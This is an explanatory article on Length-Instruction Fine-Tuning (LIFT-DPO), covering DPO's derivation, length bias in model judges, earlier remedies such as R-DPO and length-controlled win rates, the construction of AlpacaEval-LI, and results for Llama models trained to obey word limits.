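# Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT-DPO): training language models to obey word limits

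## Length bias and the case for stating a word limit

Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT) trains large language models to keep their answers within a word limit stated in the prompt. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University introduced it in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, first posted in June 2024 and presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They insert word limits into existing training examples and train on the result with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a combination they call LIFT-DPO. They developed it because of length bias, the tendency of human and model judges to prefer the longer of two responses regardless of quality.

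### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, a winner that a judge preferred and a loser that the judge rejected. Developers use large sets of these pairs to make a model's answers more like the ones people want. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to score responses, then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the language model directly on the pairs.

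Their derivation assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training should find a model that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood before preference training. This goal has an exact solution:

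$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In this formula $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it. The constant $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains for each response is a log ratio. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, this ratio is $h(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss follows:

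$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the model being trained, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. Lowering the loss makes winners more probable and losers less so. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the parameters more than pairs it already ranks correctly.

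### How model judges score, and what length does to the score

The loss has no term for length. To see how length gets in, it helps to start with the tests that developers train towards.

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 instructions resembling what people typed into a public chatbot demo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

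MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and a follow-up to each question. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a model judge either compare two answers or score a single one. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

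The same model's AlpacaEval score can change substantially depending on how much detail the prompt asks for. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%.

That experiment does not separate length from content, because a detailed answer usually contains more information. In a cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Two older judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it in two of the 23 cases (8.7%). Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based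 Preference Evaluations*. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times over, the repeated versions scored below 50% against the originals. A strong judge, then, mostly rewards additional content and rarely rewards repetition, so its preference for longer answers is harder to dismiss as a plain error.

Results for newer judges are mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict, though they used only one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Gemini and Llama judges still favoured artificially expanded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Using expanded answers is the more direct test because the experimenters controlled what the added words contained. Neither result invalidates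 the 2024 measurements for GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2.

### From the judge's taste to the model's habits

Preference pairs reflect the same taste, because people or models pick the winners. Hu and colleagues found that winners were generally longer than losers in 14 widely used preference datasets. Ten reward models they tested gave detailed answers an average score of 4.09, ordinary answers 3.23 and concise ones 1.16.

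DPO can greatly amplify a small length difference in its training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which preferred responses were on average only about 5% longer than rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries. Yet the models trained on them wrote answers twice as long on average, far outside the range of the data. Park and colleagues traced this to the reward implicit in the DPO loss. That reward had little to do with length on the training responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers.

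The loss itself may add to the effect. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains, a model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum with one term per token, so a longer response contributes more terms. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is length-sensitive for reasons of this kind, and a modified loss that cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance.

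Longer answers probably account for a minority of DPO's apparent success. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and still gained 7.0 when the reference answers matched its own in length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

### Three earlier remedies

The length-controlled win rate leaves models alone and corrects the score. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, so that the predicted probability of a win for model $m$ over baseline $b$ is

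$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms (unrelated to the DPO parameters) represent the general strength of the two models. The middle term contains the difference in length between their answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, divided by its standard deviation, and the coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, with a separate coefficient $\psi$ for each model. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally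 long.

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give more detail. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Yuan and colleagues later found that the corrected score still varies with response length.

AdapAlpaca, the remedy proposed by Hu and colleagues, compares each tested answer with a reference answer of similar length. They had GPT-4 write references in five bands (0–200 words, 200–400 and so on up to 1,000), and each tested answer is compared with the reference from its own band. They also recruited 25 people to judge the same comparisons. Under AdapAlpaca, the model judge's win rates differed from the human ones by about one percentage point on average. The length-controlled win rate was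 much further off. It gave GPT-4's concise answers 35.2%, while the human judges gave them 10.8% against the ordinary AlpacaEval references. Hu and colleagues count this against the regression, which seems a little unfair because the regression estimates the win rate at equal length, while the people were judging answers of unequal length.

R-DPO, or length-regularized DPO, is the only one of the three to act on training. Park and colleagues charge the model a price $\alpha$ for every token, replacing the reward $r(x,y)$ in the training goal with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The exact solution then becomes

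$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where its sign flips:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

Subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's, as before, gives the R-DPO loss, in which $h$ is the same log ratio as in the DPO loss:

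$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The version that Park and colleagues posted in March 2024 has a minus sign before the length term. Yuan and colleagues report that they had to reverse it when they ran R-DPO for comparison, and the derivation supports the change. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, a value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, and the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. With the plus sign the weight drops to $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, so the model learns less from a pair that may have won on length. With the minus sign it rises to $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, which pushes the model towards longer answers. Park and colleagues describe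 the term as weakening pairs with longer winners, and their regularized models did write shorter answers, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

### The argument from undefined length

Yuan and colleagues think remedies of this sort start from the wrong premise. They give the example of the prompt "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the American tennis player, which could be answered in a few sentences or several pages. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the first version of the paper, adds that the right length often depends on context, such as the application or whether the user is on a voice assistant, a phone or a laptop. A judge who sees only the prompt lacks this context. Two answers of very different length may each suit some user, so the judge falls back on a general preference for length, and training on the judge's verdicts passes that preference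 on to the model. Yuan and colleagues propose putting the missing information in the prompt, for instance by asking for 300 words or less.

The argument does expose a gap in all three remedies, since none accounts for the length the user wanted. R-DPO applies the same penalty per token whatever the user needs. The length-controlled win rate estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long. AdapAlpaca can reward a good 700-word answer to a question that needed one line, because it compares that answer with one just as long. Hu and colleagues give an example of why this matters. The prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 as judge preferred a very long analysis to a shorter reference answer, while the human judges preferred the shorter one.

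Yuan and colleagues also concede that length bias may partly reflect "a natural human preference for longer and more detailed responses", which could weaken their case. Human judgments collected by Hu and colleagues suggest that it does reflect one. People preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to the reference 61.6% of the time and its concise ones only 10.8% of the time. These figures may overstate how much ordinary users want detail, because the 25 participants all worked in the technology industry, knew language models well, and were rating answers rather than using them. Still, if most people asking about Coco Gauff would like the fuller answer, the prompt is less ambiguous than it looks, and a judge who favours that answer is often right.

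The concession weakens the claim that a preference for length is an artefact of vague prompts, but it doesn't affect the case for obeying a limit once the user has given one. Someone who asks for 50 words has said what length they want, whatever the average person prefers. However, answers of 40 and 290 words both satisfy a limit of 300, so the judge's preference for length can influence the choice between them as much as before.

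## How LIFT builds its preference pairs and trains on them

LIFT requires no new answers and no new human judgments. Yuan and colleagues add a word limit to a prompt, then decide again which of the two existing responses should be preferred. The limit always comes in the same sentence, which for 120 words is "Answer the following instruction using 120 words or less." A blank line and the original prompt follow. They count words with the tokenizer in NLTK, a Python library for processing language, and leave out punctuation. This tokenizer splits contractions, so "don't" counts as two words and the totals are slightly higher than a word processor's.

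### Two new pairs from each old one

Yuan and colleagues first discard any pair whose responses differ in length by fewer than $T=10$ words. They don't explain the threshold, but it seems sensible. If the responses had 100 and 104 words, a limit between them would have to fall in that narrow gap, and a model would have to count almost perfectly to tell which response exceeded it.

Each remaining pair gives two new pairs, which contain the same responses but state different limits:

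$$L_{\text{loose}}=\max\big(\text{len}(y_w),\,\text{len}(y_l)\big)+T$$

$$L_{\text{sep}}\sim\text{Uniform}\Big[\min\big(\text{len}(y_w),\text{len}(y_l)\big),\ \max\big(\text{len}(y_w),\text{len}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of words in response $y$. The loose limit is ten words above the length of the longer response. Both responses satisfy it, so the original winner still wins. The separating limit is drawn uniformly at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter response satisfies it, so the shorter response wins, whichever one the original judge preferred. If the original winner was the longer response, it becomes the loser, and the result is a flipped pair.

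Suppose one response has 200 words and the other 80, and the random draw gives a separating limit of 120. The original pair stays in the training data, so the model sees the same two responses three times:

| Original winner | Limit in the prompt | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | None | 200 words | 80 words |
| 200 words | 210 (loose) | 200 words | 80 words |
| 200 words | 120 (separating) | 80 words | 200 words (flipped) |
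| 80 words | None | 80 words | 200 words |
| 80 words | 210 (loose) | 80 words | 200 words |
| 80 words | 120 (separating) | 80 words | 200 words |

Taken literally, the rule can mislabel a pair. The interval includes both ends, so the drawn limit can be 200 words. Both responses then satisfy the limit, but the rule still marks the 80-word response as preferred, as if the other had broken it. With whole-number limits, this would happen once in 121 draws here, and once in 11 for responses exactly ten words apart, so few pairs would be mislabeled.

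### Why the model has to read the number

The log ratio $h$ in the DPO loss depends on the prompt, so it can change when the limit changes. Let $m(L)$ be the model's margin in favour of the longer response when the prompt states the limit $L$:

$$m(L)=\beta h(y_{\text{long}}\mid L)-\beta h(y_{\text{short}}\mid L)$$

When the original winner is the 200-word response, the two new pairs add these terms to the loss:

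$$-\log\sigma\big(m(210)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-m(120)\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the model comes to favour the long response under a limit of 210, and the second shrinks as it comes to favour the short response under a limit of 120. If the model's margin doesn't change with the limit, the total is lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals $2\log 2\approx1.39$. A model with a margin of +3 under the limit of 210 and −3 under the limit of 120 has a total of about 0.10.

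The direction of the first training step follows from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived. Both pairs start with a weight of one half, as in the R-DPO example, so the combined gradient is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta m(210)-\nabla_\theta m(120)\big)$$

Parameter changes that would raise both margins equally cancel out. What remains are the changes that make the margin depend on the limit.

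The loose pairs are essential because, with separating limits alone, a model could lower the loss by preferring the shorter response whenever the prompt contains the limit sentence, without looking at the number. The original pairs would not correct this, because their prompts lack the sentence. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sees less value in loose pairs, arguing that a model can ignore a loose limit and so must learn from the separating limits. That is true of a loose pair on its own, but when the same pair also appears with a separating limit and the preference flipped, the model has to use the number to tell the two cases apart.

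If the shorter response wins without a limit, it also wins under both limits. Such pairs lack that contrast, so the model mainly learns from them that the shorter answer was better.

Loose pairs may also teach the model how close to the limit to write. When the longer response wins under a loose limit, it is always exactly ten words below that limit. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a trained Llama 3 8B model answered a question about improving handwriting in 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80. The answers are eight to ten words under the limit, as we would expect if the model had learned the ten-word margin, but one chosen example is weak evidence.

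All of this is inferred from the loss. Yuan and colleagues did not train on loose limits alone or separating limits alone, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

### Counting the pairs

The original pairs come from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 examples from the opening turns of English conversations, with the top-ranked answer as the winner and the next as the loser. The filter removes 223 pairs whose responses differ by fewer than ten words. Of the remaining 2,977 pairs, 1,894 have a longer winner and 1,083 have a shorter one. Each yields two new pairs with length limits, for a total of 5,954.

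These totals are consistent with each other, but not with the reported number of flipped pairs. In both versions of the paper, Yuan and colleagues write that the original winner loses for exceeding the limit in 1,083 of the new pairs. Under their rule, this happens only when the original winner is the longer response, which gives 1,894 flipped pairs. The 1,083 pairs are those with a shorter original winner, which never flip.

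The LIFT paper either gives the wrong count for the flipped pairs or swaps the labels "longer" and "shorter" earlier in the passage. A wrong count is more likely. Cai and colleagues drew pairs from OpenAssistant in a similar way, and the winner was longer in 59.78% of the pairs they set aside for evaluation. With the labels as printed, that share in LIFT's original data is at least 59.2% (1,894 of 3,200). With the labels swapped, it would be at most 40.8%, even if the winner were longer in all 223 discarded pairs.

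On the stated rule and the printed labels, the new pairs divide as follows:

| Limit | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,894 | 1,083 | 2,977 |
| Separating | 0 | 2,977 | 2,977 |
| Both | 1,894 | 4,060 | 5,954 |

The shorter response is therefore preferred in 68.2% of the new pairs, compared with at most 40.8% of the original pairs. Flipped pairs, which reverse a human ranking, make up 31.8% of the new data, compared with the 18.2% implied by the figure of 1,083. The difference matters for the objection that flipping damages the quality signal. Training uses the old and new pairs together, 9,154 in all, and the shorter response is preferred in 56% to 59% of them, depending on the 223 near-equal pairs.

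By the same counts, a model that ignores the word limit can rank at most 68.2% of the new pairs correctly. When the winner of an original pair is longer, the two new pairs made from it rank the responses in opposite orders, so the model gets exactly one right. When the winner is shorter, the model can get both right. Its best possible score is therefore $1{,}894+2\times1{,}083=4{,}060$ of the 5,954 new pairs, which it can reach by always preferring the shorter response. To get the remaining 31.8% right as well, it must compare the limit with the length of each response.

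Cai and colleagues found signs of both behaviours when they trained on LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds prompts asking for a minimum number of words. In one test, they took pairs with a shorter winner and raised the stated limit in eight steps, from below both lengths to above both. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses widened and then narrowed, as it should if the model takes account of the limit. But the gap did not return to its starting value, which suggests that the limit still affected the scores when it was above both lengths.

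The language models that Cai and colleagues trained with DPO did worse. On prompts with an average limit of about 180 words, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on LIFT-plus kept every answer below 100 words, and more than 90% of its answers had 64 words or fewer. The model had learned to write short answers when a prompt included a limit, mostly regardless of what the limit was. This result does not carry over directly to LIFT, because Cai and colleagues changed the data and used other models. On the same prompts, the models that Yuan and colleagues trained wrote 140 to 161 words on average.

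### The training recipe

Yuan and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the preferred responses word by word. They then apply DPO to the original and new pairs together, so the model learns to handle prompts with and without length limits.

Starting with supervised fine-tuning makes sense because people, not the model, wrote the OpenAssistant answers. Rafailov and colleagues advise using a reference model that could plausibly have written the responses in the data. When no such model exists, they recommend first training one on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the data.

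Yuan and colleagues trained four of Meta's open models: the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion. A base model has learned only to continue text, while the chat and instruct versions have also been trained to follow instructions. For DPO, the researchers set $\beta=0.1$, used batches of 16 pairs, and tried learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, lowering the rate along a cosine curve during training. They also applied dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's internal signals at each step to discourage memorization. The Llama 2 models trained for up to 2,000 steps, or about three and a half passes through the 9,154 pairs, and the Llama 3 models for up to 20 passes.

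They rarely needed to guess when to stop, because they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 200 steps and at the end of each pass, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge its answers to 253 validation prompts. The judge worked through the prompts in two forms:

- Without a limit, each checkpoint competed against the previous checkpoint.
- With a limit, it competed against an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large. The shortest of the three models' answers to a prompt set the limit and also served as the opponent.

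They averaged the two win rates and stopped training when the average fell. This rule guards against a model that obeys limits by writing almost nothing, since such a model would lose on quality. But the rule may also stop training too early. Suppose one checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time and the next beats that one 52% of the time, while the win rate with limits stays constant. The average drops by four percentage points even though the model is still improving.

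Most limits in the training data are between 50 and 300 words, about the same range as in AlpacaEval-LI, which adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. The same three models set the limits in the validation data and in AlpacaEval-LI. Yuan and colleagues were therefore selecting checkpoints under conditions very close to those of the final evaluation, although the prompts were different.

### What the losing examples add

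Yuan and colleagues tested the two Llama 2 models on AlpacaEval-LI after each training stage to see whether supervised fine-tuning alone was enough. The violation rate is the percentage of responses that break the stated limit.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 50.5% | 2.7% |

The chat model violated word limits 28.2% of the time before any of this training, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have made it worse at obeying them.

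It is not entirely clear what data the models were trained on in the first stage. The main text describes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the original dataset, which has no added limits. The appendix with the comparison describes a model called LIFT-SFT, trained on preferred responses from data containing length instructions. If the appendix is right, the models still broke about half the limits after training on many responses that obeyed them. If the prompts had no limits, the poor results would be much less surprising, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the value of rejected responses.

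Even if the prompts did contain limits, there is good reason to expect supervised fine-tuning and DPO to give different results. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on an 80-word answer under a limit of 120 and a 200-word answer under a limit of 210, and makes both more probable. It never treats the 200-word answer as a mistake under the limit of 120. The limit also does little to help predict the next word until the answer is about to end, so it has little effect on most of the loss. DPO compares the two answers under the same limit, and it can reduce the loss by making the overlong one less probable.

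Studies suggest that much of DPO's effect comes from lowering the probability of the losing response. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked both responses during training and found that the loser's probability fell steadily, while the winner's rose slowly at first and then declined. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of both responses commonly falls. DPO widens the gap between them but does not guarantee that the winner becomes more likely. In LIFT's separating pairs, the loser is almost always a response that broke the limit, so nearly 3,000 examples push the model away from overrunning. DPO's loss function does not determine where the lost probability goes. It may go to full answers just under the limit or to very short ones, which could help explain the terse model that Cai and colleagues produced.

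Training on losing examples is also not enough if the prompts contain no length limits. Ordinary DPO on the original pairs left violation rates of 65.8% for the base model and 15.1% for the chat model, well above those of LIFT-DPO.

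## How obedience is measured and what the trained models score

The violation rates above come from AlpacaEval-LI (LI for "length-instructed"). Yuan and colleagues built it, together with the smaller MT-Bench-LI, to measure whether a model obeys a word limit and how good its answer is when it does. Both benchmarks state the limit before each prompt, using the same sentence as LIFT's training data, so a LIFT-trained model is tested on wording that appeared in its training.

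### Where the limits and the baseline come from

Both benchmarks set their word limits in the same way as the validation prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each answer the prompt without a limit, and the length of the shortest answer becomes the limit. That answer also serves as the baseline, so the baseline is always exactly as long as the limit allows. The limits in AlpacaEval-LI average about 180 words, by Cai and colleagues' count.

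AlpacaEval-LI has 802 prompts because three of the original 805 already specified a length. MT-Bench-LI uses only the opening question of each of the 80 conversations and gives each question three limits, which makes 240 prompts.

The baseline for each prompt is the shortest of three models' answers, so its strength depends on how often each model supplied it. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers exceeded the limit on 91.1% of AlpacaEval prompts, Claude 3 Opus's on 57.8% and Mistral Large's on 49.7%. An ordinary answer stays within the limit only if it is the shortest of the three, so Mistral Large supplied about 50% of the baseline answers, Claude 3 Opus 42% and GPT-4 Turbo 9%, with a few ties.

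Yuan and colleagues defend the quality of this mixture by citing the three models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, 40.5% for Claude and 32.7% for Mistral. But the figures for Claude and Mistral are length-controlled. Without that correction, which AlpacaEval-LI does not apply, they drop to 29.1% and 21.4%. The baseline is therefore probably a good deal easier to beat than GPT-4 Turbo's full-length answers. Models can still be compared with each other on AlpacaEval-LI, since they all face the same baseline, but their win rates are not directly comparable with those on AlpacaEval 2.

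The evaluation uses the same word counter as the training data. It counts each contraction as two words. It also counts each double quotation mark as a word, because the tokenizer rewrites these marks in a form that the punctuation filter misses. An answer of 178 words with five contractions therefore counts as 183 and breaks a limit of 180. The prompt doesn't mention these counting rules.

### What the win rate rewards

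The violation rate $V$ counts an answer one word over the limit the same as an answer of twice the permitted length. The length-instructed win rate $W$ adds a judgment of quality. In symbols, for $N$ prompts with limits $L_i$ and answers $y_i$:

$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{len}(y_i)\le L_i\big]\,p_i$$

The bracket equals one when the answer obeys the limit and zero otherwise, so an answer over the limit loses automatically. For answers within the limit, $p_i$ is the probability that the judge prefers the answer to the baseline. The judge receives the original instruction without the limit, according to the first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper.

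This design limits length bias but doesn't remove it. A model can no longer gain by writing 400 words when the limit is 180. But the baseline is exactly as long as the limit, so permitted answers can only match its length or be shorter, and a judge biased toward length will tend to mark down the shorter ones. The effect could matter at these lengths, because Hu and colleagues found it in TÜLU 2 answers that averaged 267 to 283 words.

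A developer can still raise the score by training a model to write up to the word limit, so Yuan and colleagues go too far when they write that length instructions remove "any potential gameability". This is much milder than the gaming they set out to stop, and some users would welcome it.

The win rate also mixes obedience with quality, and it helps to pull the two apart. If $q$ is the average of $p_i$ over the answers that obey the limit, then

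$$W=(1-V)\,q\qquad\text{and so}\qquad q=\frac{W}{1-V}$$

Yuan and colleagues report $W$ and $V$ but not $q$. The values of $q$ below are calculated from their figures.

### The models of early 2024

In 2024 some of the strongest models broke word limits constantly. These are the AlpacaEval-LI results for models that Yuan and colleagues tested without further training:

| Model | Violation rate | Mean words | Win rate | Win rate within the limit ($q$, calculated) |
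|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 187 | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 180 | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 183 | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 158 | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 154 | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 145 | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Llama 3 70B Instruct has the highest win rate, ahead of both GPT-4 models, because it rarely exceeds the word limit, which counts as an automatic loss. Among answers within the limit, the GPT-4 models do much better.

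GPT-4 Turbo violated 49.3% of the limits, but it did shorten its answers in response to them. Its answers to the same prompts averaged 277 words without a limit and 187 with one, while the limits averaged 180. It seems to have written to about the length of the limit and often gone over, especially when the limit was above 200 words. Llama 3 8B Instruct stopped about 35 words short on average. The violation rate therefore depends partly on how far below the limit a model's answers tend to fall, and a counter that splits contractions makes answers close to the limit even more likely to violate it.

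Newer models still have trouble with exact word counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models produced the requested number 49.5% of the time. When six models were allowed anywhere from 8 to 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time. These results don't show how often current models would break a limit of 180 words. A maximum is easier to meet than either target, since any shorter answer satisfies it, but the answers tested here are also far shorter than those in AlpacaEval-LI.

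### Scores after LIFT-DPO

Yuan and colleagues compared LIFT-DPO with standard DPO on all four of their models. On the Llama 2 base model, they also compared it with R-DPO, which penalizes every token. The R-DPO row uses the stronger of the two penalties they report, $\alpha=0.1$; with the weaker one, $\alpha=0.01$, 63.8% of answers exceeded the limit. All figures are for AlpacaEval-LI.

| Model | Training | Violation rate | Mean words | Win rate | Win rate within the limit ($q$, calculated) |
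|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | DPO | 65.8% | 216 | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 70B base | R-DPO | 45.0% | 178 | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 70B base | LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 151 | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | DPO | 15.1% | 135 | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | LIFT-DPO | 2.7% | 140 | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B base | DPO | 58.1% | 202 | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B base | LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 153 | 11.1% | 11.8% |
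| Llama 3 8B instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 143 | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 161 | 25.6% | 26.4% |

LIFT-DPO cut violations for every model, and the effect on the base models was very large. With standard DPO, the limit had no visible effect on the Llama 2 base model, which averaged 211 words on ordinary prompts and 216 on prompts with limits. R-DPO made its answers shorter in general, at 187 words without a limit and 178 with one. Only LIFT-DPO made the answers substantially shorter when the prompt included a limit, from 220 words to 151.

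The win rate of that model nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 13.6%, but most of the gain seems to come from avoiding automatic losses rather than from better responses. The DPO model won 13.5% of the time when it stayed within the limit (last column). Had it kept that rate and obeyed as often as the LIFT-DPO model, it would have scored about 12.5%, which accounts for roughly eight of the nine points gained.

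The calculation is rough because the two models obeyed the limit on different prompts. The DPO model obeyed it on about a third of the prompts, presumably those where its usual answer was already short enough, and these may be easier or harder than average. A fairer test would compare the two models only on prompts where both obeyed, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

Across the four models, $q$ gives no clear sign that LIFT-DPO makes permitted answers better or worse than standard DPO does. It was higher with LIFT-DPO than with standard DPO for both Llama 2 models and slightly lower for both Llama 3 models. The Llama 2 chat model reached 14.6% with LIFT-DPO, still below its 15.7% before any of this training. On MT-Bench-LI, $q$ was lower with LIFT-DPO for three of the four models, by less than one point each, and higher for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 29.5% compared with 25.4%.

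The other MT-Bench-LI results mostly agree with those on AlpacaEval-LI, though the trained models obeyed less often there:

| Model | Violation rate, DPO | Violation rate, LIFT-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 60.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 24.2% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 50.8% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 21.3% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

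Small differences in win rate deserve little weight. The chat model's gain of 1.7 points on MT-Bench-LI amounts to about four comparisons out of 240, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's gain of half a point on AlpacaEval-LI amounts to about four out of 802. The drops in violations for the base models are far too large to be noise.

A model could also get a low violation rate by writing very little whenever it meets a limit, as the models that Cai and colleagues trained on their extended version of LIFT did. Llama 3 8B Instruct does not appear to have done this. After LIFT-DPO it wrote longer answers than after standard DPO (161 words against 143) and broke fewer than half as many limits, so it seems to have learned to use more of its allowance while staying within it. Its answers also grew on MT-Bench-LI, from 142 words to 157. Since the judge may favour the longer of two permitted answers, the extra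 words could also explain part of its higher win rate there.

### Much shorter limits

To test the models on limits outside the 50 to 300 words common in the training data, Yuan and colleagues multiplied each benchmark limit by a factor, lowered in steps from 0.9 to 0.1. At a factor of 0.1, the average limit is about 18 words, and nearly all limits are below 50.

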